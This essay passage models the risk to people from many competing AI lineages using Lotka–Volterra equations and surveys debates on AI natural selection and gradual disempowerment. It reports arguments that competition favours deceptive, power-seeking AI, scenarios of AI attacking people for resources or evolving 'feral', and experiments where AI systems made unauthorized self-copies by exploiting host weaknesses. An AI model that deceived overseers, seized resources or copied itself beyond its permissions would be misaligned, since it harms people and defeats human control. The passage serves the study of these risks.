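Open conflict between AI systems could be worse for people than a truce. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people might become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AI systems, and say that a high enough risk of such wars could reverse their preference for many systems. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes how rivalry could directly cause an attack on people, with one of two misaligned AI systems moving against them to gain resources before the other does.

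That analysis concludes that peace probably requires every advanced AI, not just the average one, to have no incentive to confront people. If ten AIs each had an independent 95% chance of meeting this condition, there would be about a 60% chance that all of them met it. The analysis also notes that people might play AI systems off against each other, but describes such interactions as difficult to formalize.

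The Lotka–Volterra equations include no harm to people from fighting between lineages, because each lineage's effect on people depends only on its own abundance. One could add a harm for each pair of warring lineages, proportional to the product of their abundances. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.6, so that the lineages' total abundance stays at 100 and the ordinary load at 60, however many lineages there are. Suppose also that each pair adds N_i N_j / 100 to the load, a strength chosen only for illustration.

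With two lineages at 50 each, the load becomes 85. Ten lineages at 10 each form 45 warring pairs, which raises the load to 105, and people die out. If the ten instead form two blocs of five that fight only each other, the load is 85 again. Beren expects long rivalries to settle into two large coalitions like these. The example ignores that a war would destroy some AI instances, which would reduce the ordinary load.

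### What competition selects for

So far the lineages have kept their behaviour, but Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would make it worse. As Boudry and Friederich summarize the argument in *The Selfish Machine*, natural selection needs only individuals that differ, differences that affect survival and reproduction, and offspring that resemble their parents. AI development meets all three conditions. Companies and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and Hendrycks expects those agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". For example, an agent that will break the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it.

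An AI can be selfish in this sense without any bad intention. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control. It expects competing AIs to form an ecosystem that people may find difficult to control in the long run. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that every additional model gives selection more variation to act on. The diversity that Brin and Naam welcome would therefore speed up the process.

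The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people decide which dogs reproduce. On this view, AI systems are likewise a domesticated population, because people decide which ones to release, modify or withdraw. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign whole systems at once, whereas typical natural selection works through small inherited changes.

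*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users. The paper says the danger comes from people whose unrealistic beliefs an AI keeps confirming. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least initially, which AI systems receive computing power, but that later systems will also depend on how well earlier ones designed their descendants.

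Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much less dangerous. The security failures revealed by the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that regulators may find AI harder to control, because it has so many uses and its inner workings are opaque. Another difference is that an airline's customers share the risk of a crash, whereas an AI system can serve its buyer well at the expense of people who never chose it.

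A lineage's effect on people, b, does not appear in its own growth equation. Reducing the number of people frees a little room for the lineage, but its rivals gain from that room too. Selection therefore acts on b mainly through other traits. If lineages expand by taking land, energy or authority from people, selection will raise b. If they expand by pleasing customers and regulators, selection will tend to lower b, at least towards those whose approval counts. Hendrycks expects the first outcome, while Boudry and Friederich expect the second. Lo and Zhao get different answers depending on how accurately people reward helpful behaviour.

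Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies could select AI systems for lethality. They also concede that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. Highly intelligent AI systems might then direct their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection. That would not help people much, because the load on them depends on the lineages' effects and numbers, however the lineages evolved. A single feral lineage could be enough to endanger people, since ordinary competition from tame lineages of equal capacity would not keep it out.

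In 2026 the argument continued in PNAS. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels had warned about AI that can evolve. They distinguished breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection happens without them. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this matches the distinction between domesticated and feral. Boudry replied that the three overstated how close the feral stage is.

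Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a million uses will produce about 100 failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to it.

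Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution very dangerous but disagree about how near it is. To make that question answerable, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest assessing how far a deployed AI system has acquired the ability to evolve, with measurable thresholds for regulators. These thresholds would show when domestication was beginning to fail, which a count of rival systems would not.

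### Losing influence without an enemy

People might lose out even if no AI system is hostile. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AI replaces both, the dependence weakens, and human influence can erode through many decisions that are each reasonable.

Rivalry can speed this up. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical states run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One focuses on its citizens' pleasures, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may conquer the first, and may eventually dispense with its own citizens. The essay therefore recommends that people stay economically relevant.

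The equations can represent part of this process as a fall in people's carrying capacity, for instance because they can no longer earn enough to buy land and food. With ten lineages and b = 0.4, about 29 people survive at a capacity of 100, about 19 at 90, about 8 at 80, and none below 73. The lineages' effect on people is the same in every case.

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people's influence, whereas a Lotka–Volterra model tracks only population sizes. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Cattle are therefore very successful if success means abundance, but they have no say in what happens to them. People could likewise meet every condition for survival in the model while others decide how they live.

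The Scientific American essay also gives a reason for hope. Animals and plants evolved new ways of living, but bacteria and other single-celled organisms survived, and some found new homes in animals' guts. Machines do not need the oxygen and organic food that people need, so a niche for people might remain, especially if machines went to mine the outer planets and left Earth alone.

A niche protects people to the extent that it lowers b. Even with different diets, people and AI systems can compete for land, as when a solar farm and a wheat field need the same site. Bacteria are a very large group, and many of their species may have disappeared, whereas people are one species. The essay itself notes that many early Cambrian animals, which lived over 500 million years ago, left no descendants.

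Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist, compares the variety of AI to the spread of microbes, plants and animals across a landscape. In Genetic Literacy Project's *What will humans be like generations from now in a world transformed*, Brooks describes the current relationship between people and AI as a possible mutualism, in which each provides something the other needs. But mutualists can evolve into parasites. Brooks suggests that social media platforms made a similar change, first helping people stay in touch and later taking time from their sleep and friendships. In the equations, b would start below zero and rise above it. Competition for attention could push many AI products in that direction at once, so adding rivals would not average out the harm.

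### Planning agents, property and law

One objection to this approach is that AI systems are agents rather than species. *Instrumental succession* argues that much speculation about AI wrongly assumes that it will behave like living organisms. Evolution shaped animals' goals around reproduction, while engineers build AI. Agents can also plan, sign contracts and obey laws, so ecological equations may be the wrong tool.

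Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would badly harm both. They propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights that corporations already have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property. Both sides would then have more to lose by fighting.

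Part of the objection misunderstands the equations, which describe numbers and rates and do not require any drive to reproduce. Law determines who may use land and energy, and so changes the coefficients and carrying capacities, but it does not remove the limits on either resource. A rule that reserved farmland for people would lower b as long as somebody enforced it. Beren points out that property would mean little under a single dominant AI, which could reassign it at will. Legal protection may therefore depend on a balance of power.

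The rest of the objection still holds. A treaty, a ban or a betrayal can change every coefficient in a day, so no one can use constant coefficients to forecast what agents that plan will do.

The equations can still help judge a proposed agreement by its likely effects. When there are many lineages, the load on people depends on the ratio of b, the lineages' effect on people, to a, the competition between them. A treaty between AI lineages that halves a must also at least halve b, or people will end up worse off. An agreement that covered only peace among the AI systems would not meet that condition, so people would need to be a party to it, with enough power to insist on their terms.
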